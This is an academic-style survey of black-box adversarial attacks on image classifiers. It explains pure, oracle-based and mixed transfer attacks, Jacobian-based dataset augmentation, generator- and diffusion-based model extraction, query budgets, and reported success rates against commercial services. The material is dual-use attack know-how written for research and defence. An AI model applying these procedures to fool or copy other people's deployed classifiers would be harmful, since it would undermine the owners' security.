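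Adversarial training is one way to get a smoother model, since it teaches a network to keep its label when a picture changes slightly. *Defense That Attacks* compares ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks as synthetic models, with no queries to the targets. Ordinary targets kept an average accuracy of 32.88% against examples made on ordinary networks and 26.58% against examples made on adversarially trained ones. The difference was larger for adversarially trained targets, which kept 48.09% and 13.16% respectively. Anyone who publishes a robust network therefore also gives attackers a better synthetic model.

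*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no such benefit on CIFAR-10. It ranks 68 defended networks by how well they resist a strong white-box attack, picks one at random from each tenth of the ranking and uses these as synthetic models. The correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. This is compatible with the finding in *Defense That Attacks*, which compares defended networks with ordinary ones rather than with each other. The CIFAR-10 experiment could also easily miss a moderate effect because it uses only ten networks.

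A synthetic model's simplicity is a less reliable guide to attack strength. Alecci and colleagues cite work by Demontis and colleagues in which simple synthetic models gave stronger attacks because their gradients were more stable, but Alecci and colleagues' own results did not follow that pattern. In *NetGuise*, attacks built on the larger of two synthetic models transferred better in all three test environments.

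The evidence for using several synthetic models is more consistent. Jalwana and colleagues found that using three two-class models instead of one increased the drop in the targets' accuracy from 20.51 to 33.63 points. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) advises attackers to use as many models as they can, and to mix ordinary and adversarially trained ones before considering architecture. Removing either type of model hardly affected success against targets of the other type.

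The choice of synthetic model can affect results enough to distort research on attacks. Many papers test a new attack by running it on one ordinary ResNet-50. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) achieves high success rates under the same rules through its choice of synthetic model, and warns that such tests can overstate how well attacks transfer.

### What the training data cannot reveal

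Better architectures, smoother models and larger groups of models all improve the attacker's guess about how a classifier trained on this data *usually* behaves. They don't show the attacker how this particular target, $F$, differs from the usual one. The adversarial example $x'$ depends only on the picture, the training data and the attacker's own choices, and $F$ influences none of these.

Some difference between the attacker's synthetic model and the target is unavoidable, as the separately trained copies in *NetGuise* show. A defender can deliberately make the difference much larger, for example by transforming every picture before classifying it. Training more synthetic models would not help the attacker notice this, because they would all learn from the same untransformed pictures and true labels.

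*Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks, like other known black-box attacks, are not guaranteed to succeed. A pure attacker can test an example only on synthetic models, so they discover a failure only after submitting the example.

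## How does the oracle-based attack work without the training set?

An attacker without the training set can have the target label any picture, but has few pictures worth submitting. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues tried submitting random noise, but the synthetic models they trained on the target's labels failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like real inputs. They started from a few real pictures instead and used the partly trained synthetic model to generate more. The oracle-based setting is based on this attack.

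### Growing a training set from a few pictures

The attacker collects some seed data $S_0$, for instance ten examples of each handwritten digit, and chooses an architecture that suits the task. They then repeat the following round, numbered $\rho$:

1. Submit the new pictures in the set $S_\rho$ to the target $F$ and record the hard labels.
2. Train the synthetic model $G$ from scratch on every picture labelled so far.
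3. Make one new picture from each picture in $S_\rho$ and add it to the set, which becomes $S_{\rho+1}$.

After the last round, the attack continues as in the pure version.

Papernot and colleagues call the third step Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. Let $g(x)$ be the synthetic model's score vector. Its Jacobian $J_G(x)$ is a table with one row per class and one column per pixel value. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial g_i / \partial x_j$, the rate at which the score for class $i$ changes with pixel value $j$. The attacker takes the row for the label that the target returned, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel value by a small step $\lambda$:

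$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \big\{\, x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_G(x)[F(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\big\}$$

The Jacobian is taken with respect to the input. When Mahmood and colleagues restate the algorithm in their 2019 paper, they say it is with respect to the model's parameters, but that must be a slip, since their own formula adds the result to $x$. Their synthetic network has more than a million parameters and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so derivatives with respect to the parameters could not be added to the picture.

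Take a "picture" with only two pixel values, $x = (0.5, 0.2)$, which the target labels "cat". Suppose the derivatives of the synthetic model's cat score are $(0.8, -0.3)$. The signs are $(1, -1)$, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the new picture is

$$(0.5,\ 0.2) + 0.1 \cdot (1,\ -1) = (0.6,\ 0.1)$$

The cat score of the synthetic model $G$ rises by roughly $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.11$. The attacker then submits the new picture to the target. If the target also returns "cat", its cat region probably extends in that direction. If it returns "dog", the target has a boundary between the two points that $G$ may lack, and the next round of training can add one to $G$. Papernot and colleagues chose these directions because the output changes quickly along them, so a model needs more examples there to copy it. They wanted to match the target's boundaries with few queries, not to build the most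 accurate classifier.

The attacker will later need the same directions to make adversarial examples. With the usual loss, $-\log g_y(x)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \big(-\log g_y(x)\big) = -\frac{1}{g_y(x)} \nabla_x g_y(x)$$

The signs of the loss gradient are the opposite of those in the Jacobian's row for $y$. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would move the same cat to $(0.4, 0.3)$. The augmentation step therefore goes in the opposite direction to an FGSM step, and it raises the synthetic model's confidence in the label instead of lowering it.

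### Keeping the number of queries down

Every round doubles the set, so $n$ seeds become $n \cdot 2^\rho$ pictures after $\rho$ rounds. A hundred seeds grow to 6,400 pictures in six rounds and to 102,400 in ten. The attacker queries the oracle once for each picture.

Papernot and colleagues added two refinements in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. One is reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a random sample from a list of unknown length. After $\sigma$ ordinary rounds, the attacker augments only $\kappa$ randomly chosen pictures per round, and the total becomes

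$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

With 100 seeds, $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, ten rounds cost $800 + 2{,}800 = 3{,}600$ queries instead of 102,400.

The other refinement reverses the step every $\tau$ rounds:

$$\lambda_\rho = \lambda \cdot (-1)^{\lfloor \rho / \tau \rfloor}$$

Papernot and colleagues suggest that this helps because repeated steps in one direction push values to the limits of their range. If the signs in the example stayed the same, the picture would go from $(0.6, 0.1)$ to $(0.7, 0)$, and the second value could not fall any further. It may also help because a step with its sign reversed is an ordinary FGSM step on $G$, so the attacker asks the target to label pictures very like the adversarial examples they will eventually submit.

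After nine rounds, a synthetic neural network agreed with a target neural network on 78.01% of test digits without either refinement, 89.28% with the alternating step, and 82.90% with both the alternating step and sampling. Sampling therefore lost part of the gain but required far fewer queries. Alternation did not help when a neural network imitated a decision tree. Agreement fell from 62.75% to 61.10%, and to 48.62% once sampling was added.

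Raising the step size $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 hardly changed the synthetic model's accuracy, but it weakened the attack, cutting the target's error rate on adversarial examples from 22.35% to 10.82% at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

### The experiments of 2016

Papernot and colleagues first attacked MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers for its users. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later got access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They never saw its architecture or training method. They then attacked it as an outsider would, using two different sets of seeds. One was 150 images from the MNIST test set, and the other was 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad. Neither set came from the training data, although Mahmood and Rathbun later described this attacker as holding part of it.

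Over six rounds, the synthetic model's accuracy on test digits rose from 24.86% to 81.20% with the MNIST seeds and from 18.70% to 67.00% with the trackpad digits. The attack used FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$.

The researchers next attacked a classifier they had trained to recognize 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They also attacked digit classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained for them. The table gives the results at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The query counts for the MNIST seeds at MetaMind and for the traffic signs come from the doubling formula.

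| Target | Seeds | Queries | Synthetic model | Adversarial examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, digits | 150 test digits | 9,600 | Neural network | 84.24% |
| MetaMind, digits | 100 trackpad digits | 6,400 | Neural network | 78.72% |
| Traffic signs | 500 or 1,000 | 32,000 or 64,000 | Neural networks | 64.24% to 69.03% |
| Amazon, digits | 100 | 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
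| Amazon, digits | 100 | 800 | Neural network | 87.44% |
| Google, digits | 100 | 800 | Logistic regression | 88.94% |
| Google, digits | 100 | 2,000, both refinements | Logistic regression | 97.72% |

The rates count every altered test picture that the target got wrong, including some it would have got wrong anyway. For the digit classifiers, these add at most about 5 percentage points to MetaMind's rate and 8 to Amazon's and Google's. The digit attacks could also make large changes, altering every pixel by up to 30% of the full range. According to Amazon's documentation, its classifier was a logistic regression, which explains why another logistic regression imitated it so well. Such models are also especially easy to fool. The experiments showed that a handful of seeds and a few hundred labels could be enough, but the task was easy.

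An attacker does not need to recover the target's parameters. Papernot and colleagues report that an earlier attack, which did so by solving equations, used 108,200 queries on a network with 2,225 parameters. Their own attack needed only 2,000 queries to train synthetic networks with over 100,000 parameters, though with no guarantee that these closely matched the target.

They also tested two defences, adversarial training and defensive distillation, on digit classifiers of their own. A target trained on adversarial examples with $\epsilon = 0.15$ misclassified only 10.12% of the examples made directly on it with FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.3$, but 38.54% of those made on a synthetic model. The defence had mostly hidden the target's useful gradient, and an attacker could use the synthetic model's gradient instead. When the training examples used $\epsilon = 0.3$, the misclassification rate for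 examples made on a synthetic model fell to 1.31%. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the scores of the first, also stopped FGSM from working directly on the target, but it did not stop attacks that used the synthetic model.

### Generators in place of seeds

An attacker can easily find seed images of digits, but may have none for a more specialised task. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the seeds with a generator, a neural network that turns random noise into pictures. The target labels these pictures, and the synthetic model trains on the labels. At the same time, the generator is trained to produce pictures on which the two models' labels still differ, so that the synthetic model keeps getting examples it can learn from.

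Left alone, a generator like this tends to produce only a few classes. Zhou and colleagues gave theirs a separate branch for each class. If $H(z, n)$ is the picture that branch $n$ makes from noise $z$, the generator's loss is

$$L_H = e^{-d} + 0.2 \cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(G(H(z, n)),\, n\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the synthetic model's outputs and the target's, so the first term shrinks as that distance grows. $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when $G$ assigns the picture to class $n$. The target's label would be a better check, but using it would require the target's gradient, so the attack uses the synthetic model's label instead.

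The attack was run once with the target's scores and once with only its hard labels. For comparison, a network was also trained on the target's own training set, which amounts to a pure attack. The table shows untargeted success rates for the basic iterative method (BIM), also called iterated FGSM.

| Target | Trained on the target's data, no queries | Generator, with scores | Generator, hard labels |
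|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
| Online digit classifier on Microsoft Azure | 66.25% | 96.42% | 98.35% |

With hard labels, attacks built with the generator were clearly weaker than attacks built with the training data on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They were stronger on Azure, where they also outperformed the version with scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the Azure classifier, which had an accuracy of 91.93%, and to overfitting in the version with scores. Querying the target without training data is therefore not reliably better than having the training data without queries, at least when the target returns only a label.

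Attacking without seeds took far more queries. On Azure, the success rate levelled off after about 20 million queries with hard labels and 2 million with scores. Papernot and colleagues had used 100 seeds and 800 queries against an Amazon digit classifier of similar accuracy. They probably allowed larger changes to the pictures, but that hardly accounts for a factor of 25,000 in queries. Zhou and colleagues point out that their queries are all different pictures, which makes them harder to trace than many near-copies of one picture. They also note that the finished synthetic model can be used to attack any number of pictures without further queries.

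Later work on copying classifiers, usually called data-free model extraction (DFME), uses the same contest between a generator and a synthetic model. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes several versions, including MAZE, which searches for the pictures on which the two models disagree most and estimates the missing gradient from the target's scores. If the target returns only hard labels, a slight change to a picture usually doesn't change the label, so the estimate is zero.

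Attackers who see only labels need other ways to steer the generator. DFMS-HL adds terms to the generator's training loss that keep the generated pictures varied in class. DFHL-RS generates pictures close to the decision boundaries, where a label is more informative, and reuses them to save queries.

### Pictures from diffusion models

An untrained generator sends the target noise in its first queries. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which produce realistic pictures from a written description, avoid this because they are already trained on real pictures. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted a diffusion model with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and made 200,000 pictures per dataset. They trained a synthetic model on these pictures with the class names as labels. They then submitted a sample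 of the pictures to the target and continued training on the hard labels it returned.

On CIFAR-10, the synthetic model had an accuracy of 80.6% before the attacker made any queries. It reached 81.5% with 5,000 queries and 87.86% with 200,000, compared with about 94% for the target. Most of what the synthetic model learned therefore came from the diffusion model and the class names. Without that first stage, its accuracy was only 47.9%. Until the queries start, this attacker resembles the one who collected photographs by class name from Flickr and Google, except that the pictures are artificial. The attack is "data-free" only in the sense that the attacker collects no data, although the makers of the diffusion model collected a great deal.

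For adversarial examples, Shi and colleagues allowed 150,000 queries and changes of 8 levels out of 255. They ran the older methods under the same limits, including TEBA, another attack that needs no real data. Their *Appendix* adds the results with scores. These are untargeted BIM success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Hard labels | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot's augmentation | 10.76% | 10.92% |
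| DaST | 11.94% | 12.53% |
| DFME | 19.54% | 20.17% |
| TEBA | 55.43% | 56.83% |
| Shi and colleagues | 70.79% | 98.68% |

The headline figure in the paper's abstract, 98.68%, comes from the column with scores, so it doesn't apply to a target that returns only labels. The low figures for the older methods need some caution because they come from a competitor's experiments. Zhou and colleagues' own paper reported 28.42% for DaST with hard labels, probably with smaller changes. However, they let training run until it stopped improving, whereas Shi and colleagues capped the queries, so DaST may need more queries.

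*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion more selectively. Stable Diffusion builds each picture from a block of numbers called a latent. DiMEx searches the latents for pictures whose classification is uncertain, meaning that the target's scores are spread evenly over the classes. It then queries the target with a cluster of slight variations on each picture, so that the synthetic model can learn the shape of the nearby boundary.

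They measured how often the synthetic model gave the same label as the target. The hard-label results on CIFAR-10, with Knockoff Nets as a method that submits existing public pictures, were:

| Method | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 35.4% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| DFME | 25.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% |
| DiMEx | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |

DiMEx does better when queries are scarce, but the generator overtakes it once there are enough to train on. The same happens on street-view house numbers and traffic signs, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, DiMEx still leads at 100,000 queries, by 59.4% to 40.0%. It is unclear how the search works with hard labels, because a label alone gives no measure of uncertainty to guide the search. The early lead may come more from the realism of the pictures than from the search.

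The two diffusion papers also report different results for DFME. Shi and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 hard labels, at 10.5% accuracy. Thesia and Suthar report 25.1% agreement with only 2,000 and 62.3% with 10,000. Accuracy and agreement are different measures, but they can't differ by much when the target is right more than 90% of the time. Both papers use a ResNet-34 as the target and a ResNet-18 as the synthetic model. Both also find that diffusion models have an advantage over generators at small budgets, but the size of that advantage is uncertain until someone explains the gap in the DFME results.

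### Does a closer copy give a stronger attack?

Thesia and Suthar do not report how many adversarial examples transfer from their synthetic models, and agreement on labels is only a rough guide to transfer. On traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial examples from a synthetic model with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from two models with 71.42%. They concluded that accuracy and transfer were not strongly correlated.

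The digit experiments suggest a closer link between a synthetic network's accuracy and how often its adversarial examples transfer to the target. Across nine synthetic networks with different architectures, the reported figures give a correlation of about 0.88. Most of that correlation comes from four networks. The one that shared the target's architecture was best on both measures, with 82.81% accuracy and 75.74% transfer. The three without convolutional layers were worst on both, with at most 54.45% transfer. Among the other five, accuracy is almost no help to an attacker choosing which to use.

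DaST is the most striking exception. On CIFAR-10, its synthetic model with access to scores was only 25.15% accurate, where guessing gives 10%. Its adversarial examples still worked 59.71% of the time, slightly more often than those from a network trained on the target's data. Shi and colleagues found that as the synthetic model trained on generated pictures, its attack success peaked in the first five epochs and then declined, even though its accuracy kept rising. They recommend stopping training early if the goal is to attack the target rather than copy it.

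In the experiments, increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 200,000 raised accuracy from 84.22% to 87.8% and BIM success from 68.79% to 99.32%. The 99.32% is hard to reconcile with the 70.79% reported for hard labels at 150,000 queries, so the steep rise probably applies to an attacker who sees scores.

Agreement between two models on ordinary test pictures can mislead because most of those pictures are not close to a boundary. The models can give the same labels and still have gradients that point in different directions, and the attack uses the gradient to choose how to change a picture. Papernot and colleagues checked how often the loss gradients of the synthetic model and the target had the same sign at each pixel across 10,000 test digits. The signs matched more often than expected by chance, mainly in the middle of the picture where the digit is, and the match improved over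 the rounds of augmentation. Networks whose examples transferred less well also had fewer pixels where the signs usually matched. But the statistic they used to test for a relationship did not rank the networks correctly. It was lowest for the network that shared the target's architecture, whose adversarial examples transferred best.

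## How does the mixed attack combine the two, and why should it be stronger?

The mixed attack runs the same loop as Papernot's oracle-based attack, but it starts with the target's whole training set instead of a few seeds, which Mahmood and Rathbun put at 0.3% of the training data. Nguyen and colleagues call it more powerful than both the pure and the oracle-based attack. It should be at least as strong as either, because an attacker with both the training data and oracle access can run either attack. Whether it is stronger depends on how well the attacker uses the extra information.

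### The loop and its settings

In each round, the attacker uses the target to label every picture in the set and trains the synthetic model on those labels. Jacobian-based augmentation then doubles the set for the next round.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues start with all 50,000 training pictures for CIFAR-10 or all 60,000 for Fashion-MNIST. They run $N = 4$ rounds, with a step size of $\lambda = 0.1$ in the augmentation. The synthetic model is the same small network as in the pure attack, and it trains for 100 epochs. The training set doubles from one round to the next:

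| Round | CIFAR-10 pictures | Fashion-MNIST pictures | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 60,000 | None |
| 2 | 100,000 | 120,000 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 240,000 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 480,000 | 7/8 |

Taken literally, the procedure makes another 400,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 at the end of the fourth round, but the attacker never labels those pictures or trains on them, so it can skip this step.

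Each set contains the one before it, so an attacker who keeps the target's earlier answers needs 400,000 queries in total, compared with 750,000 for one who resubmits the whole set each round. Resubmitting helps only if the target can give different answers to the same input, as some defended classifiers do.

Nguyen and colleagues also mention an augmented set of $2^5 \cdot 50{,}000$ samples, or 1.6 million. That size fits six rounds rather than four, which end with $2^3 \cdot 50{,}000$. One version of their paper lists $N = 6$, a value they took from Papernot's attack, so the larger figure is probably left over from that version. Any query count for the mixed attack therefore needs to be reported with the number of rounds, since two more rounds quadruple it.

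After four rounds, each original picture has seven synthetic variants. Three are one augmentation step away from it, three are two steps away, and one is three steps away. The step size of 0.1 is fairly large. Pixel values span a range of 1, so each step is about 25 levels out of 255, twice the change that the attacker may make to a CIFAR-10 picture in the final attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker therefore learns how the target classifies synthetic pictures somewhat outside the region where the adversarial examples will be. On Fashion-MNIST, where the limit is 0.15, the pictures one step away fall inside that region.

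More rounds of augmentation can't give the synthetic model the variety that the 50,000 real photographs provide. Starting from 150 seeds, eleven doublings would give 307,200 pictures, not far short of 400,000, but these would be 2,048 versions of each seed, and many pixel values would have reached the end of their range. Nguyen and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier test of MulDef, a defence that uses several networks. The test started from 150 pictures and trained the synthetic model on only 2,400, which they consider far too few for a good imitation.

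### How much does relabelling add?

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the loop needs no queries when $N = 1$ and becomes the pure attack. With one round, the attacker trains once on the original pictures and uses no synthetic ones. Needing no queries assumes that the attacker already knows the target's answers, which is exactly true only if the target gives every picture in its training set the true label. Otherwise, there are two different one-round attacks, one that trains on the true labels with no queries and one that trains on the target's labels with 50,000.

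How much they differ depends on the target's error rate on its own training data. If this rate is $r$, relabelling changes

$$r \cdot |\mathcal{X}_0|$$

labels, where $|\mathcal{X}_0|$ is the number of original pictures. A target that fits its training data perfectly has $r = 0$, and the 50,000 queries tell the attacker only that it does.

$r$ can be small even for a target that makes many mistakes on new pictures. Mahmood and colleagues built several versions of Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence that applies randomly chosen changes to each picture before classifying it. One version for CIFAR-10, which they later replaced with a better one, was 98.87% accurate on the training pictures but only 62.65% on the test pictures. Relabelling the training set with this version's answers would have changed only about 565 of the 50,000 labels. An attacker who queries the target on the training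 set is asking about the pictures for which its answers are easiest to predict.

The few labels that do change may still be useful, because they show where the target's boundary differs from the true division between the classes. Relabelling also matters more when the attacker's pictures come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in the same study was 92.78% accurate on unseen pictures, so it would mislabel about 3,600 of 50,000 such pictures.

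If the attacker has the full training set, most of any improvement probably comes from the synthetic pictures, although *Beware the Black-Box* presents relabelling as the step that adapts the attack to the target.

### What do the synthetic pictures add?

As in the oracle-based attack, the target's label for each synthetic picture shows whether the synthetic model agrees with the target on that picture. A pure attacker could make the same picture but would have to guess its label. The natural guess is the label the synthetic model already predicts, so training on it would do very little to make the model more like the target.

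The target's answers matter most when it behaves normally on its training pictures but unusually on others. For example, a classifier that resizes every picture before labelling it may give the expected label to all 50,000 originals, because it learned from resized versions of them. The effect of the resizing can show up in its answers to the other 350,000 pictures.

The published comparisons set the pure attack against mixed attacks that include synthetic data, so they measure the gains from relabelling and synthetic data together. An easy way to separate the two would be to run the one-round version with the target's labels. Its difference from the pure attack would come from relabelling, and its difference from the four-round attack would come from the synthetic data and the longer training that goes with it.

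### Queries while making the adversarial example

The mixed attacker can also query the target after training the synthetic model. Nguyen and colleagues give a procedure for a targeted attack that takes up to ten steps along the synthetic model's gradient. After each step, the attacker submits the picture to the target and stops if it returns the chosen wrong label. In the pure version, the attacker instead stops when the synthetic model's label changes.

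The mixed attack can succeed more often than the pure attack even if both attackers have the same synthetic model. With a limit of 0.05, each step changes a pixel value by 0.005. Suppose a picture crosses the synthetic model's boundary at the fourth step and the target's boundary at the sixth. The pure attacker stops after a change of 0.02, and the attack fails. The mixed attacker sees that the target's label has not changed, continues to 0.03 and succeeds.

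A pure attacker could avoid this failure by always taking all ten steps. The mixed attacker would still have an advantage on pictures that fool the target at the sixth step but not at the tenth. The checks also take few queries, at most 10,000 for 1,000 test pictures.

It is unclear how much this affected the measurements. Nguyen and colleagues ran their attacks with the CleverHans software library, whose versions of these attacks may not stop early. If the experiments did follow the printed procedure, part of the difference between the pure and mixed attacks is unrelated to how well the synthetic model imitates the target.

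### The argument from inclusion

The mixed attacker should also do well for a more general reason that doesn't depend on augmentation or any other detail of the method. With the same resources, it can run any pure attack by making no queries, and any oracle-based attack by ignoring all the training data except the seeds.

Let $\alpha^*(D, q, T)$ be the highest success rate that any attack can reach with at most $D$ original pictures, $q$ queries and $T$ computing steps. The formal definition of Nguyen and colleagues counts queries and computing steps together in $T$, but the argument is easier to follow with separate limits. If the oracle-based attacker has $d$ seed pictures, with $d \le D$, then

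$$\alpha^*(D, q, T) \;\ge\; \max\big\{\, \alpha^*(D, 0, T),\; \alpha^*(d, q, T) \,\big\}$$

The left side is the best mixed attack. The right side has the best pure attack, which makes no queries, and the best oracle-based attack. Every attack counted on the right also falls within the limits on the left, so the best mixed attack can't be worse than either of them.

The mixed attacker must have everything the other two have. For example, Papernot's attack used digits drawn on a trackpad, which were not part of the training data, so a mixed attacker would need those digits as well.

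The inequality still holds if the target penalizes queries, for example by blocking customers who submit too many pictures, because a mixed attacker who expects this can make fewer queries or none. Papernot and colleagues warn that many queries make an attacker easy to detect, so an attacker who runs all four rounds regardless may do worse than one who never queries.

### "At least as strong" is not "stronger"

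The two sides of the inequality can be equal. For example, a target might classify "pictures" that consist of a single pixel value between 0 and 1, labeling them "dog" above some threshold and "cat" below it. An attacker can locate the threshold to within 1/1,024 with ten queries, each halving the interval. The attacker then knows practically everything about the target, and training data would add nothing.

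Queries also add nothing if the attacker can already copy the target exactly. Suppose the attacker has all the training data and knows the target's architecture, the training method and the random numbers used in training. They can repeat the training and get the same parameters, at least if their software and hardware behave identically to the defender's. A pure attacker could then run a white-box attack on the copy.

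Real image classifiers lie between these extremes. They are too complicated to map with a realistic number of queries, and the training data doesn't determine them completely. The attacker can probably learn something from each resource that the other doesn't provide. The mixed attacker is therefore probably stronger in practice, but the inequality alone does not prove this.

It also concerns the best possible attack, which nobody knows how to find. The four-round attack with $\lambda = 0.1$ is one particular method, and it could be weaker than a pure attack, because more labelled data does not always give a better synthetic model for this purpose. Seven eighths of its final training set consists of distorted pictures, and a small network trained to fit them all may imitate the target less well on ordinary pictures. Papernot and colleagues found that a larger augmentation step weakened their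 attack, and Shi and colleagues found that attack success fell as training on generated pictures went on.

The recipe also discards some information. When a defence returns the null label for a picture, Mahmood and colleagues leave that picture out of the training set, because an untargeted attack looks for any wrong label. If the synthetic model could output the null label, the attack might produce a picture that the target flags as suspicious, which counts as a failure. Keeping these pictures would mean changing every untargeted attack to avoid the null label, and the researchers leave open whether that would be worthwhile.

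The attacker has therefore used a query without gaining a training example. If the rule extends to original pictures, the mixed attacker may train on fewer of them than the pure attacker, who keeps them all with their true labels. A null label also shows where the defence starts flagging inputs as suspicious. The best mixed attack would presumably use this information, or at least keep the true label when an original picture gets a null label.

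Differences in computing time can also make comparisons between recipes misleading. If the synthetic model trains for 100 epochs in every round, the four rounds process 75 million pictures, counting repeats, against 5 million for the pure attack. With the same computing time, a pure attacker could train 15 synthetic models and attack them all together. Using several models was the most reliable way to improve the pure attack in earlier experiments, so comparing the mixed attack with a pure attack that uses only one model gives the mixed attacker an advantage that the inequality does not assume.

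Experiments can't measure $\alpha^*$ directly, because the success rate of any particular attack is only a lower bound on that of the best attack with the same resources. If a particular mixed attack does worse than a pure one, the inequality still holds and the mixed attack is a poor one. If it does better, a better pure attack than the one tested may still exist.

### Which attackers can be ranked?

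The inequality ranks two attackers only if one has at least as much of everything as the other. The table shows four attackers who might attack the same CIFAR-10 classifier, assuming that the mixed attacker with 1% of the data also runs four rounds. The oracle-based attacker has as many seeds and queries as in one of Papernot's attacks on MetaMind.

| Attacker | Real pictures | Queries for training |
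|---|---|---|
| Mixed, full training set | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Pure, full training set | 50,000 | 0 |
| Mixed, 1% of the training set | 500 | 4,000 |
| Oracle-based | 150 | 9,600 |

If all attackers have equal computing time and the smaller sets of pictures are part of the training set, the full mixed attacker's best attack is at least as good as any other attacker's. This doesn't rank the other three against each other. The pure attacker has more pictures than the oracle-based attacker but no queries. The mixed attacker with 1% of the data can query the target but has only a hundredth of the pure attacker's pictures, so its attack is not necessarily stronger than the pure one. The two attackers at the bottom of the table can't be ranked either, because one has more pictures and the other has more queries.

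Nguyen and colleagues give a reason to expect the oracle-based attack to beat the pure one, which is that its synthetic model deliberately imitates the target. This is plausible when the attacker can make enough useful queries, but the reasoning doesn't establish how many are enough. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, which attack did better depended on the target.

### Using queries to choose between models

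The inequality compares the best attacks but doesn't show how an attacker would know which attack is best. A mixed attacker can find out by testing. Papernot and colleagues suggest choosing an architecture in a similar way, by training several synthetic models and keeping the one whose adversarial examples succeed most often.

A mixed attacker can train one synthetic model as a pure attacker would, on the original pictures and true labels, and another as an oracle-based attacker would, on a few seeds and their augmented versions. They then:

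1. set aside some pictures for testing;
2. make an adversarial example from each picture on each of the two models;
3. submit all of these to the target and count the successes;
4. use the more successful model for the real attack.

With 1,000 test pictures, this takes 2,000 queries, or 0.5% of the 400,000 in the four-round attack. It is also fairly reliable. If the true success rates are 50% and 60%, the measured difference has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the attacker will almost never choose the worse model. If the rates are 50% and 52%, the attacker will choose the worse model nearly a fifth of the time, but that lowers the success rate by only 2 points. The attacker can also test the four-round model as a third candidate, in case that recipe turns out badly.

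The attacker can do better still by choosing separately for each picture. They make one adversarial example on each model, try both on the target and keep one that works. If the two models succeed with rates $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_O$, and both succeed on a share $\alpha_{\text{both}}$ of the pictures, the combined success rate is

$$\alpha_{\text{either}} = \alpha_P + \alpha_O - \alpha_{\text{both}}$$

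For example, suppose that out of 100 pictures, the pure model's examples fool the target on 60, the oracle-based model's on 50, and both on 35. The attacker succeeds on 75, compared with 60 for the better model alone. A pure attacker could also make examples from two models, but would have to submit one without knowing whether it works.

The combined attack succeeds more often than either part alone whenever each model succeeds on at least one picture where the other fails. The attacker has to spend time training both models and make up to two extra queries per picture. If the weaker model succeeds only on pictures that the stronger one already handles, $\alpha_{\text{both}}$ equals the weaker model's success rate, and training the weaker model gains the attacker nothing.

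## Is the mixed attack stronger against undefended classifiers?

When both attackers have the whole training set and train the same small network, the mixed attack is clearly stronger. With MIM, Mahmood and colleagues fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier 61.6% of the time in the pure setting and 74.1% in the mixed one. On Fashion-MNIST, the rates were 64.9% and 88.9%. The advantage is less certain when the mixed attacker has only part of the data, and two of the six white-box methods they tried did worse in the mixed setting.

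### The experiments

The figures come from two overlapping studies. The 2019 paper by Mahmood and colleagues compared the pure attack with the full mixed attack, and *Beware the Black-Box* added mixed attacks in which the attacker has 1% to 75% of the training data. The CIFAR-10 target was a ResNet56, and the Fashion-MNIST target was a VGG16 with an accuracy of 93.56%.

Both attackers trained the same small synthetic network with the same settings. They then altered the first 1,000 test pictures that the target classified correctly.

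With 1,000 pictures per attack, the difference between two mid-range success rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. This reflects only the random choice of test pictures. Training is also random, so a second synthetic model trained the same way would give a somewhat different rate.

The two papers' figures for the full mixed attack come from different runs, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much success rates vary between runs. On CIFAR-10, MIM succeeded 72% of the time in the first paper and 74.1% in the second. On Fashion-MNIST, its rates were 90% and 88.9%. FGSM varied more, with 83% and then 76.6% on Fashion-MNIST. The same comparison isn't possible for the pure attack, because all 24 of its success rates agree between the papers to within rounding, and the second paper almost certainly reuses the first one's runs.

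### When both have all the data

These are the untargeted success rates from the second study, for attackers with the full training set:

| Method | CIFAR-10, pure | CIFAR-10, mixed | Fashion-MNIST, pure | Fashion-MNIST, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.7% | 66.6% | 57.1% | 76.6% |
| BIM | 54.7% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 87.7% |
| PGD | 54.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 88.2% |
| MIM | 61.6% | 74.1% | 64.9% | 88.9% |
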